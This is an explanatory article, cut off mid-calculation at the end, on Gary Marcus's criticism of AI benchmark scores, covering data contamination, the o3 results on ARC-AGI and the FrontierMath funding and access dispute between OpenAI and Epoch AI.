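# Gary Marcus on AI benchmark scores, data contamination and the FrontierMath episode

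## What does Marcus say is wrong with headline benchmark scores?

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University who writes the newsletter *Marcus on AI*. He argues that the benchmark scores AI companies announce make their systems look more capable than they are.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems used to score and compare AI models. Companies put these scores at the centre of product launches. Marcus's best-known case is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had funded it and had access to most of it when the company announced a record score in a December 2024 broadcast. But his criticism began with ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles featured in the same broadcast, and his general argument is easiest to follow with that test.

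Three charges are easy to confuse: that OpenAI hid a conflict of interest, that one particular score was inflated, and that benchmark scores in general overstate capability. Each needs its own evidence, since a reader can accept one and reject the others.

### How a score can mislead

People care about a benchmark score mainly because it suggests how a model will do on problems outside the test. A model that solves 60% of the test problems should solve about 60% of other problems of the same kind, but only if the test problems are as new to it as the others would be. A student who has memorised the exam paper gets full marks, but those marks don't show what the student can do. Language models learn from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, so any published problem may already be in their training data.

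Contamination, or data leakage, is the presence of test problems or answers, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Take a model that can solve 20% of a benchmark's problems unaided. Suppose that 30% of the problems leaked into its training data, and that it recalls the answers to 90% of those. Its score is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41,

or 41%, about double its real ability. (The sum ignores leaked problems that the model has forgotten but could solve anyway. They would add a little over half a point.) An outsider sees only the 41%, and a model that honestly solves 41% of the problems would get the same number. Fresh problems separate the two, because on those the contaminated model falls back to 20%. This is why test-makers keep some problems secret.

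Secrecy helps less against training to the test, which means shaping a model towards a known benchmark without necessarily training on the test itself. A developer can train on similar problems instead, and can easily generate many of them by altering known ones, a technique called data augmentation. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, flipped and rotated the grids of ARC-AGI puzzles and swapped their colours, which turned one puzzle into many with the same underlying rule. When they left these variants out, their system solved 55% fewer puzzles.

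A developer can also train to the test just by using test scores to choose between versions of a model. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, worried about this in their own contest. They had given contestants about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles, and each score reveals a tiny amount about the puzzles' contents.

The third problem is selective presentation, in which a company picks the tests, settings and rivals that appear on its chart. This problem is unrelated to how the model learned. A recent example involves the scaffold, the software around a model during a test, such as its tools, prompts and limits on length. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scores at best 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which lets it carry forward only its own visible notes, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests.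 OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%, according to an EconoTimes report of October 2026. Both scores are correct, but a reader who sees only one gets a different impression of the model.

### The argument of December 2024

In a live broadcast on 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented o3, a model that works through long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. Some viewers concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual ability, had arrived or was close. Marcus replied in posts on 21 and 22 December. Neither post lays out his argument in order, but it goes roughly as follows.

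In *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, Marcus starts from a claim he had been making for 26 years, that neural networks cope better with problems that resemble their training data than with problems that don't. He then notes that OpenAI chose to show mathematics, coding and IQ-style puzzles. Problems of those kinds are somewhat predictable, so a company can generate masses of synthetic practice problems in advance. A high score might therefore reflect practice on similar problems, and might not carry over to open-ended tasks, which are too unpredictable to write practice problems for.

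OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 worked or what it was trained on, and the public could not yet use it. So Marcus wanted outsiders to test it on many different kinds of task before anyone believed it was reliable. He still called the best results "truly impressive", naming ARC-AGI and FrontierMath.

Stated this way, Marcus's conclusion is only that the scores leave open whether o3 could do much outside the tested fields, which seems right. But the scores aren't evidence that it couldn't, and in places Marcus claims more than he has grounds for. For instance, he suggests that OpenAI would have called the model GPT-5 if it were robust across most problems. He takes the lesser name as a strong hint that the model's scope was limited, though companies choose product names for many reasons.

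The argument also depends on it being possible to prepare for the test problems. Marcus's first case, ARC-AGI, is an awkward one for him because its designer built it to make preparation useless.

### o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle usually shows three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule, and none needs more than basics such as counting and the idea of an object. Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5%.

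Chollet and colleagues describe four sets of puzzles: 400 easy public ones for training, 400 harder public ones for self-testing, 100 "semi-private" ones and 100 fully private ones. The semi-private set is for commercial models, which run on their owners' servers. The puzzles have to pass through those servers, so they could leak.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published the December test results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). On the semi-private puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% when it generated six samples per puzzle and 87.5% when it generated 1,024. The second run used about 172 times as much test-time compute, which is the computation used to answer questions rather than to train the model.

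Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks and argued that brute force could not explain it, since no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to the same result. In the same post he wrote that ARC-AGI is "not an acid test for AGI". He did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he thought its score might fall below 30% on the next version of the test.

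Marcus, in *o3 "ARC AGI" postmortem megathread*, made three complaints about the demonstration. One was that OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC-AGI puzzles without making this clear on air. The company told ARC Prize that it had used 75% of the public training set, which is 300 puzzles. Marcus acknowledged that the rules allow this, but he objected that an ordinary viewer would think the model had seen only a few sample items before the test, as a person would. He also said that a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about not targeting the test had made the confusion worse. An OpenAI employee replied that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the final model had received no extra tuning for them.

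This is a mild and permitted form of training to the test. It is not contamination, because the 300 puzzles were not the ones that ARC Prize scored. The organisers also had a rough check for overfitting, which is when a system has learned particular examples better than the general skill. Chollet and colleagues treat a result as overfit if the scores on the public and semi-private puzzles differ by more than 10 points. o3 passes, because its scores of 82.8% and 91.5% on the public evaluation puzzles differ from its semi-private scores by 7.1 and 4.0 points. But the check would miss any advantage that raises both scores equally, such as familiarity with the puzzle format.

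The second complaint, that nobody had tested an o3 without the ARC-AGI training, is therefore the important one. Such a test would have shown how much of the 75.7% came from the practice puzzles. ARC Prize admitted in its own report that this test hadn't been done, and according to Marcus, Chollet publicly agreed that the comparison would have been the best thing to present. Without this standard control, the size of the advance was unclear.

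Marcus's third complaint was that OpenAI's and Chollet's graphs both omitted results from other groups, including the MIT team of Akyürek and colleagues, whose result he placed about halfway between o3 and its predecessor o1. He had a point, because the omissions made o3's gain look larger. Compared with GPT-4o's 5%, o3 appears to jump 70 points, but its lead over the best earlier entry on the same 100 puzzles, the programmer Jeremy Berman's 53.6%, is 22 points. However, the leading rivals were systems built specifically to solve these puzzles, while o3 was a general model. Chollet was also not hiding how far the field had come, since ARC Prize wrote in the text of its report that a large ensemble of cheap contest entries could reach 81% on the private set.

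### The retest

After OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, ARC Prize ran its puzzles again. In *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, Marcus quoted Mike Knoop of ARC Prize, who said that the run at the "high" reasoning setting kept timing out, returned answers for fewer than half the tasks, and used up a test budget of more than $50,000. Marcus wrote that the best stable result was 56%, well below the advertised 75%. He said he was getting "Theranos vibes", a reference to the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. In the same post he also discussed FrontierMath, suspicions about Meta's scores, and current models' poor results on a new mathematics olympiad.

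ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) supports part of this. At the high setting, o3 answered 37 of the 100 semi-private puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize refused to rank that result because the puzzles o3 answered first were also the ones it was more likely to solve, so the high setting had no valid score at that point. At the medium setting, o3 scored 53%, with seven missing answers counted as wrong. O3-medium, which Marcus called "a different model", was the same released o3 with a lower limit on its reasoning.

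ARC Prize reported a proper score of 60.8% for the high setting in June, in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. The timeouts had happened because the way the test software requested answers did not suit very long runs. The table compares the main results on the semi-private puzzles.

| System | When tested | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 18% |
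| Akyürek and colleagues | 2024 | 47.5% |
| Jeremy Berman | 2024 | 53.6% |
| December o3, low compute | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| December o3, high compute | December 2024 | 87.5% |
| Released o3, medium setting | April 2025 | 53% |
| Released o3, high setting | June 2025 | 60.8% |

This is hard to call a failure to replicate, because a replication ordinarily repeats the same procedure on the same thing, and here almost everything had changed. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December one. It could handle images, was tuned for chat and product use, and had less test-time compute available. The December model cost between 50 and 400 times as much per puzzle, depending on which ARC Prize price estimate one uses. OpenAI also had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI puzzles, though some indirect exposure was likely.

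The retest therefore gives no reason to think the December score was false. ARC Prize had measured that score itself, on puzzles it had not published. The retest does support a complaint about presentation, because OpenAI announced a score in December and four months later sold a model under the same name that could not reach it.

The retest also partly supplies the control that Marcus asked for, and the result doesn't especially favour him. Without direct training on the puzzles, o3 still scored 53% to 61%, against 18% for o1-preview. The practice puzzles, the extra compute and the change of model together account for the 15 points between 60.8% and 75.7%, and nobody has published a way to separate their effects. Practice may have helped a good deal, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gain since GPT-4o.

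Marcus also suggested that the MIT team had already done better than the released o3, with 61%, "if the measures are the same". They weren't. Akyürek and colleagues got their 61.9% on the public puzzles, by combining their method with a second program. On the semi-private puzzles the organisers recorded 47.5% for the team, below o3 at the medium setting. The organisers' figure for the team on the public set was 62.8%, a gap of 15 points, so the result Marcus held up against OpenAI fails the overfitting check that o3 had passed. (The gap may owe something to the puzzles themselves, since the organisers suspected that their sets were not equally hard.)

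Evidence from the people who run the test later supported his broader worry that a company can prepare for puzzles it has never seen. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC-AGI colour codes, although the test software had given it only numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI. They infer that its training data contained a lot of ARC-AGI material. They argue that a model can overfit to the hidden puzzles without seeing them if the public ones are similar enough, and they believe this is happening on the first two versions of the test. They cannot tell how large the effect is or whether anyone intended it, and they still regard the underlying gains as real progress.

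The released o3 had scored under 3% on the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, at its low and medium settings. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles by December 2026. The third version replaces the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. With the scaffold that preserves its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra finished 96% of the levels in fewer moves than the median human who completed them. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models only do well on puzzle formats they have practised. But the games still fall short of the open-ended tasks Marcus was asking about because, as ARC Prize points out, they have fixed rules and definite goals.

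## What was kept from the public about FrontierMath, and what did Marcus say?

ARC Prize had measured o3's ARC-AGI score itself, but nobody outside OpenAI had measured its FrontierMath score, the other big result of the December 2024 broadcast. OpenAI ran that test in-house, on problems it had paid for and owned. Until January 2025, the public did not know that OpenAI owned them.

### The benchmark at its launch

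Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath on 8 November 2024. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) presented the benchmark as much harder than existing tests. The best models were already scoring above 90% on two popular mathematics benchmarks, GSM-8K and MATH. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the hundreds of problems in FrontierMath, each of which would typically take a specialist hours or days to solve.

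To prevent contamination, Epoch required every problem to be new and unpublished. A short program marks the answers, which are whole numbers or other exact mathematical objects such as matrices. The answers are large or complicated enough that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one. Epoch tried six models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, and gave them plenty of time and a tool for running code. None solved more than 2% of the problems.

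### From the launch to the clarification

On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch revised its FrontierMath paper the same day. This fifth version added a sentence thanking OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. Readers still could not tell from the paper that "support" meant money, or that OpenAI had the problems and their solutions.

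That came out in mid-January 2025, when an Epoch contractor using the name meemi posted a complaint on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it in *AI #100* (2025), an issue of his newsletter. According to meemi, Epoch had not told the contributing mathematicians about OpenAI's funding, even after 20 December. It had also made them sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to discuss problems by email or write them up in common online tools, to prevent leaks. Meemi believed that most contributors assumed only Epoch would ever run the test.

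Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied on the forum that this had been a mistake. He said the contract had stopped Epoch from revealing the funding or OpenAI's access until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, but said there was a verbal agreement not to use them in training. Epoch published a fuller account on 23 January.

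The difficulty of the problems also caused resentment. Epoch's launch announcement had quoted two winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, on how hard they found the research-level problems they had seen. But according to *some lessons from the openai frontiermath debacle*, another LessWrong post, about a quarter of the benchmark was at the level of mathematics olympiads, contests for school students. Half was of medium difficulty, and only the last quarter would take an expert weeks.

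Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told the journal *Science* that it would be "game over for mathematicians" if AI got anywhere on the FrontierMath dataset. He later complained in an online discussion, Ericson and Rute's *Open open benchmarks* (2025), that someone had tricked him into saying this and that the affair had been a publicity stunt. He also objected to the format, because finding the right number is not the same as proving a theorem.

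Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, had said in December that o3 solved problems at all three levels. He also said that, of the problems Epoch had seen models solve, about 40% were from the easiest level, 50% from the middle one and 10% from the hardest. If o3's correct answers were spread in the same way, it solved about 40% of the easiest problems, 25% of the middle ones and 10% of the hardest. (For example, 40% of o3's 25.2% score is about 10 percentage points, and the easiest level made up 25% of the problems.) That would still be a huge advance on earlier models. But o3 would have solved far fewer than a quarter of the problems that had impressed the Fields medallists, and viewers could not tell this from OpenAI's single figure.

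### What the agreement said

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the main terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them. It has the statements and solutions for 250 (the shared problems) and would receive only the statements for a planned set of 50 (the held-out problems). OpenAI had also commissioned a harder set.

Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to give the problems or answers to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November launch and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

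In this account, Epoch did not mention any ban on training. The only known promise is the verbal one Besiroglu described, and it did not impress his readers. One of them, Mikhail Samin, offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse to put the promise in writing. A contributor to the benchmark answered that a written promise would not reassure him much either, because outsiders might have no way to check it and companies sometimes train on data without noticing.

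Epoch now discloses on its page for the hardest problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Where the accounts differ

Besiroglu's reply suggested that a safeguard was already in place, a hold-out set unseen by OpenAI that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". But bruce, a forum user who kept a dated summary of the dispute, noted on 19 January that Glazer had said this set did not exist yet; Epoch was still developing it.

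A later statement from Epoch to Mowshowitz mostly explains the contradiction. Epoch had sent OpenAI about 200 of the 300 problems in early December. The two then agreed to reserve 50 of the remaining 100, and Epoch paused deliveries. By the time of the statement, Epoch had finished about 70 of those 100 but had not picked the 50. OpenAI had therefore never seen some of the problems, but no finished test had been made from them, so nobody could have used the safeguard to check o3's score in December.

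The planned safeguard was also weaker than Glazer had suggested. He had written that Epoch would test o3 on problems to which OpenAI had no "prior exposure". But under the agreed terms, OpenAI would receive the statements of the 50 problems, run its own model on them and send the outputs to Epoch for marking.

The economist Paul Romer called this arrangement an illusion of a hold-out set. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he pointed out that a company with the problem statements can pay mathematicians to solve them. That would be easy, but it would take a deliberate effort to cheat, whereas a company with the solutions can contaminate a model by accident or score new versions whenever it likes. Withholding the solutions makes both harder, so it offers some protection, but only against a company that is careless or mildly opportunistic.

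The other disagreement is about who was responsible for the secrecy. Besiroglu blamed the contract, but Epoch AI later said the contract had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. These statements are compatible if the contract barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's name and its access to the data, but not from saying that there was a corporate sponsor. Besiroglu said Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that it had funding from an AI lab, without naming the lab.

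OpenAI's terms explain why contributors didn't hear its name before 20 December, but Epoch accepts that its own failure left so many of them unaware that any AI company was involved. Once the partnership was public, Epoch took another month to explain the ownership and access, and it didn't say that OpenAI had stopped it from doing so sooner. OpenAI could also have explained them, in the broadcast or at any time afterwards.

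Some contributors might have refused to take part, because they did not want to help an AI company make its models more capable. One wrote under *some lessons from the openai frontiermath debacle* that he could tell from the beginning that there was an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was an obvious guess. He drafted an email to withdraw but never sent it, and later thought he had been right to stay. Daniel Litt, who wrote one of the problems, did not feel misled at all.

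### Marcus's charges

In December, Marcus called o3's FrontierMath result impressive; his complaints then were about ARC-AGI. He changed his mind after the January revelations. He commented that month in posts on X, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, and in an interview with *Fortune*.

Marcus wrote on X that OpenAI had "made a mockery of the benchmark process". He also wrote that the December presentation seemed to have been "rigged". He complained that the company had not disclosed which problems o3 solved, the reasoning behind its answers, or whether any of the problems were in its training data. He asked whether OpenAI had trained on the problems or created synthetic data tailored to them. He predicted that o3 would perform very unevenly on problems for which OpenAI did not have plenty of samples to study.

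Some of Marcus's criticism was wrong or went too far. He first claimed that legitimate competitors could not even try the benchmark. He then corrected this to say that they could try it but could not get the full set of problems and solutions, which gave OpenAI "a large and unfair advantage". The corrected claim is consistent with the contract. He also criticised OpenAI for not letting Epoch run the hold-out test, but there was no finished hold-out set to run; Besiroglu's wording may have misled him. His word "rigged" also implies that OpenAI arranged the result, which unequal access alone does not show.

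He was just as harsh in the interview in Davos on 20 January. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes him as calling the public presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" from a scientific perspective. He was criticising the whole presentation, not just FrontierMath, and said that OpenAI had deliberately structured it to look closer to AGI than it was.

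Marcus then asked OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch and how much of a competitive advantage they had given it. He also asked how much it had trained, "directly or indirectly", on the material it could see, and how much it had used data augmentation on that material. If OpenAI would not be transparent about this, he said, people should not take it seriously.

This criticism was better than the charge of rigging because it specified which facts would settle the matter. It also covered more than training on the test problems themselves, since a promise not to do that might not rule out training on imitations of them.

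The charge of deliberate deception is harder to judge. Mowshowitz, who was also very critical of OpenAI, suspected there was no specific plan. He thought the company habitually made confidential deals with all its data suppliers, and that nobody there had noticed why a benchmark was different. The known facts fit either explanation. Epoch asked for permission to name OpenAI before the launch and got it just in time for o3, but neither party has explained the delay.

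Two other remarks by Marcus are easily mistaken for comments on FrontierMath. In a January post about AGI, he wrote that Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI knew how to build it gave him "Elizabeth Holmes vibes", a reference to the founder of Theranos. That post does not discuss FrontierMath, and a passage about the benchmark below it is a reader's comment. His "Theranos vibes" remark came in an April post and was mainly about the ARC-AGI retest. In the same post he made a narrower, well-founded complaint about FrontierMath, that OpenAI had privileged access to data its competitors lacked and did not acknowledge it.

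### The replies, and what a promise not to train leaves out

OpenAI had not answered *Fortune*'s question about training when the article appeared on 21 January. A few days later Nat McAleese, a researcher at the company, said in public statements collected by bruce that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". He said the company had not trained on data derived from, inspired by or aimed at FrontierMath. He also said that staff had downloaded the problems long after the training data was frozen, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce.

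This answers Marcus's questions about training and augmentation fairly completely, and goes further than the verbal promise. The last part is especially important because a company can gain from a benchmark without training on it.

Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each able to solve 20% of problems of a certain kind, and tests them all on the same 200 problems. Chance alone will move each score up or down, with a standard deviation of

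√(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the ten will on average be about one and a half standard deviations too high. The company can then announce roughly 24% for a model whose real ability is 20%, and it has kept its promise not to train on the problems. Versions of the same model usually succeed and fail on many of the same problems, so the real effect would probably be smaller. Picking the luckiest of a few versions could certainly not turn 2% into 25%.

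Frequent testing can also help a company make real progress by showing which methods work. For example, *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* suggests that OpenAI could have used the problems to check a process reward model, a second model that grades the steps of a solution. The author does not claim this happened. If it did, the score might be quite accurate, but OpenAI would have had a research tool that its rivals lacked. One commenter doubted the advantage was large, since OpenAI could set aside some of its own training problems or hire mathematicians to write new ones.

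If the 200 problems arrived in early December, OpenAI had them for less than three weeks before the broadcast. That is little time to build a training programme around them, which supports McAleese's account, but plenty of time to compare a few finished versions. The only evidence that staff had already chosen a version is McAleese's word.

Glazer wrote on Reddit that he personally thought OpenAI's score was "legit", meaning that the company had not trained on the dataset. He said OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results, but that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had finished its own evaluation.

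Romer thought this naive. In science, he argued, a lie ends a career when it comes out, but a technology company may need to mislead people only until it has beaten its competitors. He was sure that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently, but Epoch later ran its own test of the released model. His general argument is a good reason not to rely on OpenAI's reputation as proof. But he offered only a motive for lying, not evidence that OpenAI had lied.

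Jason Rute, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion with Buzzard, thought people were being too hard on Epoch. Ericson and Rute record him asking why people shouldn't trust OpenAI and Google now, having loosely trusted them for years to keep public benchmarks out of their training data. He expected the o3 result to more or less hold up. His question about the score is fair, because access to test problems is normal in this field and doesn't imply cheating. But every company has the same access to a public benchmark, and everyone knows it, whereas one company had the FrontierMath solutions when outsiders thought none did.

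The facts behind the conflict of interest are undisputed. Epoch acknowledges that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access its competitors did not. It also acknowledges that it did not disclose OpenAI's involvement for the first six weeks, or the ownership and access terms until January. None of the documents shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or on imitations of them. OpenAI's denial is specific and plausible, but the company is an interested party and published no training records to support it. Scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have are a better guide to whether the access helped.

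## Did OpenAI's access inflate its FrontierMath scores?

When Epoch AI tested OpenAI's models itself in 2025, the models scored less than half of what OpenAI had announced. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that the o3 released in April solved about 10% of the problems, against the 25% OpenAI claimed in December. Epoch had earlier measured 11% for a smaller model, o3-mini, which OpenAI said solved over 32% when it could run Python code.

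Cheating could produce gaps like these, but so could several harmless differences between the tests.

### Explaining the gaps

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, spent more test-time compute, or tested on different problems. OpenAI used a set of 180 problems dated 26 November 2024, while Epoch used 290 from February 2025. For o3, a change of model may also have played a part, since OpenAI had told ARC Prize that the released o3 was not the one from December. The remaining possibility is that OpenAI's access to the problems helped.

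The different problem sets can't explain the whole gap. Suppose the 290 problems include the earlier 180. OpenAI's 32% means o3-mini solved about 58 of the 180. Even if it solved none of the other 110, it should have scored 58 out of 290, or 20%, in Epoch's test. The same calculation gives about 16% for o3. Epoch had removed ten problems to publish them, which could shift these figures by a few points. The Python tool doesn't explain the gap either, because Epoch's scaffold also had one.

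More compute is the most likely explanation for OpenAI's higher scores. Glazer pointed out that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each contained two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. The lower scores are close to what Epoch measured. The December chart showed the two o3 scores as differently shaded bars, which Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* took to mean low and high compute. Glazer said that the higher scores came from far longer reasoning than users could get, but he didn't know exactly what OpenAI had done. He thought it might have combined extreme compute with better scaffolding or a majority vote over many attempts.

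Epoch's later experiments with GPT-5 give some idea of how much the number of runs and the token limit can affect a score. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of the Tiers 1–3 problems in a single run, but 46% at least once in 32 runs. It had scored 25% when Epoch limited it to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem instead of a million. Epoch was still using the lower limit when it tested o3.

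Even always picking the right answer out of 32 attempts would have raised GPT-5's score by a factor of only about 1.6, whereas o3's two scores differ by a factor of 2.5 and o3-mini's by nearly 3. So extra attempts probably don't explain the whole difference, and OpenAI must also have got more out of each attempt.

Memorisation is a poor explanation for the gaps. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch's tests. If o3-mini had learned those solutions in training, it should have recalled them in Epoch's tests too, since recall takes little compute. This argument fails if OpenAI tested a different internal version, as it did with o3. It also doesn't rule out subtler uses of the problems, such as tuning a private scaffold to do well on them.

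OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 28% of the hardest problems, which looks odd because it is barely worse than the model's overall score. In Epoch's own runs, o3-mini did much better on the easiest problems than on the rest. Memorisation would flatten the scores, because a hard problem's answer is no harder to remember than an easy one's. But Glazer, who had the model's written reasoning from the high-scoring run, described extremely long passages in which it caught its own mistakes and backtracked until it was confident. The model seems to have been working the problems out, although Glazer hadn't finished his analysis.

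OpenAI also had little time to train the December version of o3 on the problems. That defence is weaker for o3-mini, which came out six weeks later, and doesn't apply to the models of 2026.

The gaps therefore don't show whether access helped. They do show that OpenAI put forward scores that its customers could not reproduce.

### Shared and held-out problems

Comparing a model's results on two groups of problems within the same test is more informative, because the compute, scaffold and model version are identical for both groups. If OpenAI's access helped, its models should do better on the shared problems than on the held-out ones.

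OpenAI has the statements of all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3, but Epoch eventually held out the solutions to 53 of them. In Tier 4, the harder set added in 2025, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 unpublished problems with their solutions. Epoch holds out both the statements and the solutions of the other 20.

Epoch AI has reported results for three OpenAI models in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The p-values in the table come from the counts in those reports. Each is the probability of a difference at least this unusual arising by chance if neither access nor difficulty had any effect.

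| Model | Set | Shared problems solved | Held-out problems solved | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | 0.2 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received, the opposite of what a leak would cause. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 problems. If those 18 were spread at random, about 7.5 would be among the 20 held-out problems, but 11 were. Under a random spread, Fisher's exact test gives a 3.5% chance of 11 or more, or about 7% if equally unlikely results in the other direction (four or fewer) are included.

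In Tiers 1–3 the difference does go the way a leak would push it, by 10 points. But 53 is a small number of problems. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)) ≈ 0.076,

or 7.6 points. A gap usually has to be about twice its standard error before statisticians take it seriously, so only a gap of roughly 15 points would stand out. Even if access really gave the model a 15-point advantage on the shared problems, a test of this size would miss it about half the time.

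A moderate advantage in Tiers 1–3 therefore remains possible. If GPT-5.4 Pro's 42% on the held-out problems were its true ability, its overall score of 50% would be about 8 points too high. An 8-point correction would eliminate its lead over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 43.8% on Tiers 1–3 in a table that OpenAI published with its next model, GPT-5.5. Even then, GPT-5.4 Pro would be far better at these problems than any model that existed in 2024.

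Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's results that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". That is right, but the three Tier 4 results together are less reassuring than they look, because the models tend to solve the same problems and so the results aren't independent. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that any model had solved before it.

The held-out problems in Tier 4 may be easier for AI models, which could hide a real advantage from OpenAI's access. If GPT-5.4 Pro would have solved 55% of the held-out problems and 15% of the shared ones without that access, its actual 25% on the shared problems would include a 10-point boost, even though the comparison would seem to show no advantage.

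Another company's model would make a good control. If a Google model, whose maker has none of the solutions, also did better on the held-out problems, the difference would come from the problems. It would then be suspicious if OpenAI's models did relatively better on the shared problems than the Google model did. Epoch's reports on these records don't give other companies' scores on the two sets separately.

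Even the held-out problems in Tier 4 aren't completely secret, because their statements pass through OpenAI's servers when Epoch tests the company's models on them. For instance, Epoch typed the problems into the ChatGPT website by hand to test GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch does take this kind of exposure seriously, and ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers for data security.

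A small experiment avoids some of these difficulties. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by the mathematician Joel Hass, he suggested a different, harder formulation, and the model solved that too. Memorising the original answer would not have been enough. This is only one problem, but altering many problems in this way would be a good test for memorisation.

None of this settles what happened with o3, because Epoch appears never to have published a held-out score for it. In March 2025, a mathematician who had written one of the sample problems commented that no held-out results seemed to be public. He was responding to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a former mathematics olympiad medallist who could not reconcile o3-mini's high score with its poor attempts at school competition problems.

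A held-out score for the released o3 would have been of little use anyway. At 10%, it should solve about five of the 53 problems, give or take two. A score for the December model would have been more useful, since a model that could really solve 25% should get about 13 right, while one that could solve only 10% should get about five. But the held-out set wasn't ready in December, and OpenAI never released that model.

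### The June 2026 audit

All the scores so far come from v1, the original version of the benchmark, which turned out to contain many mistakes. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. On 11 May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

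The corrected version, v2, came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems (147 of the original 350). Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4.

Wrong answers in the key usually lower scores. Because the answers are so hard to guess, a model that solves a problem correctly will almost never give the wrong answer that the marking program expects. If a model can solve 60% of the problems, but a third of the official answers are wrong, it scores only

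0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4,

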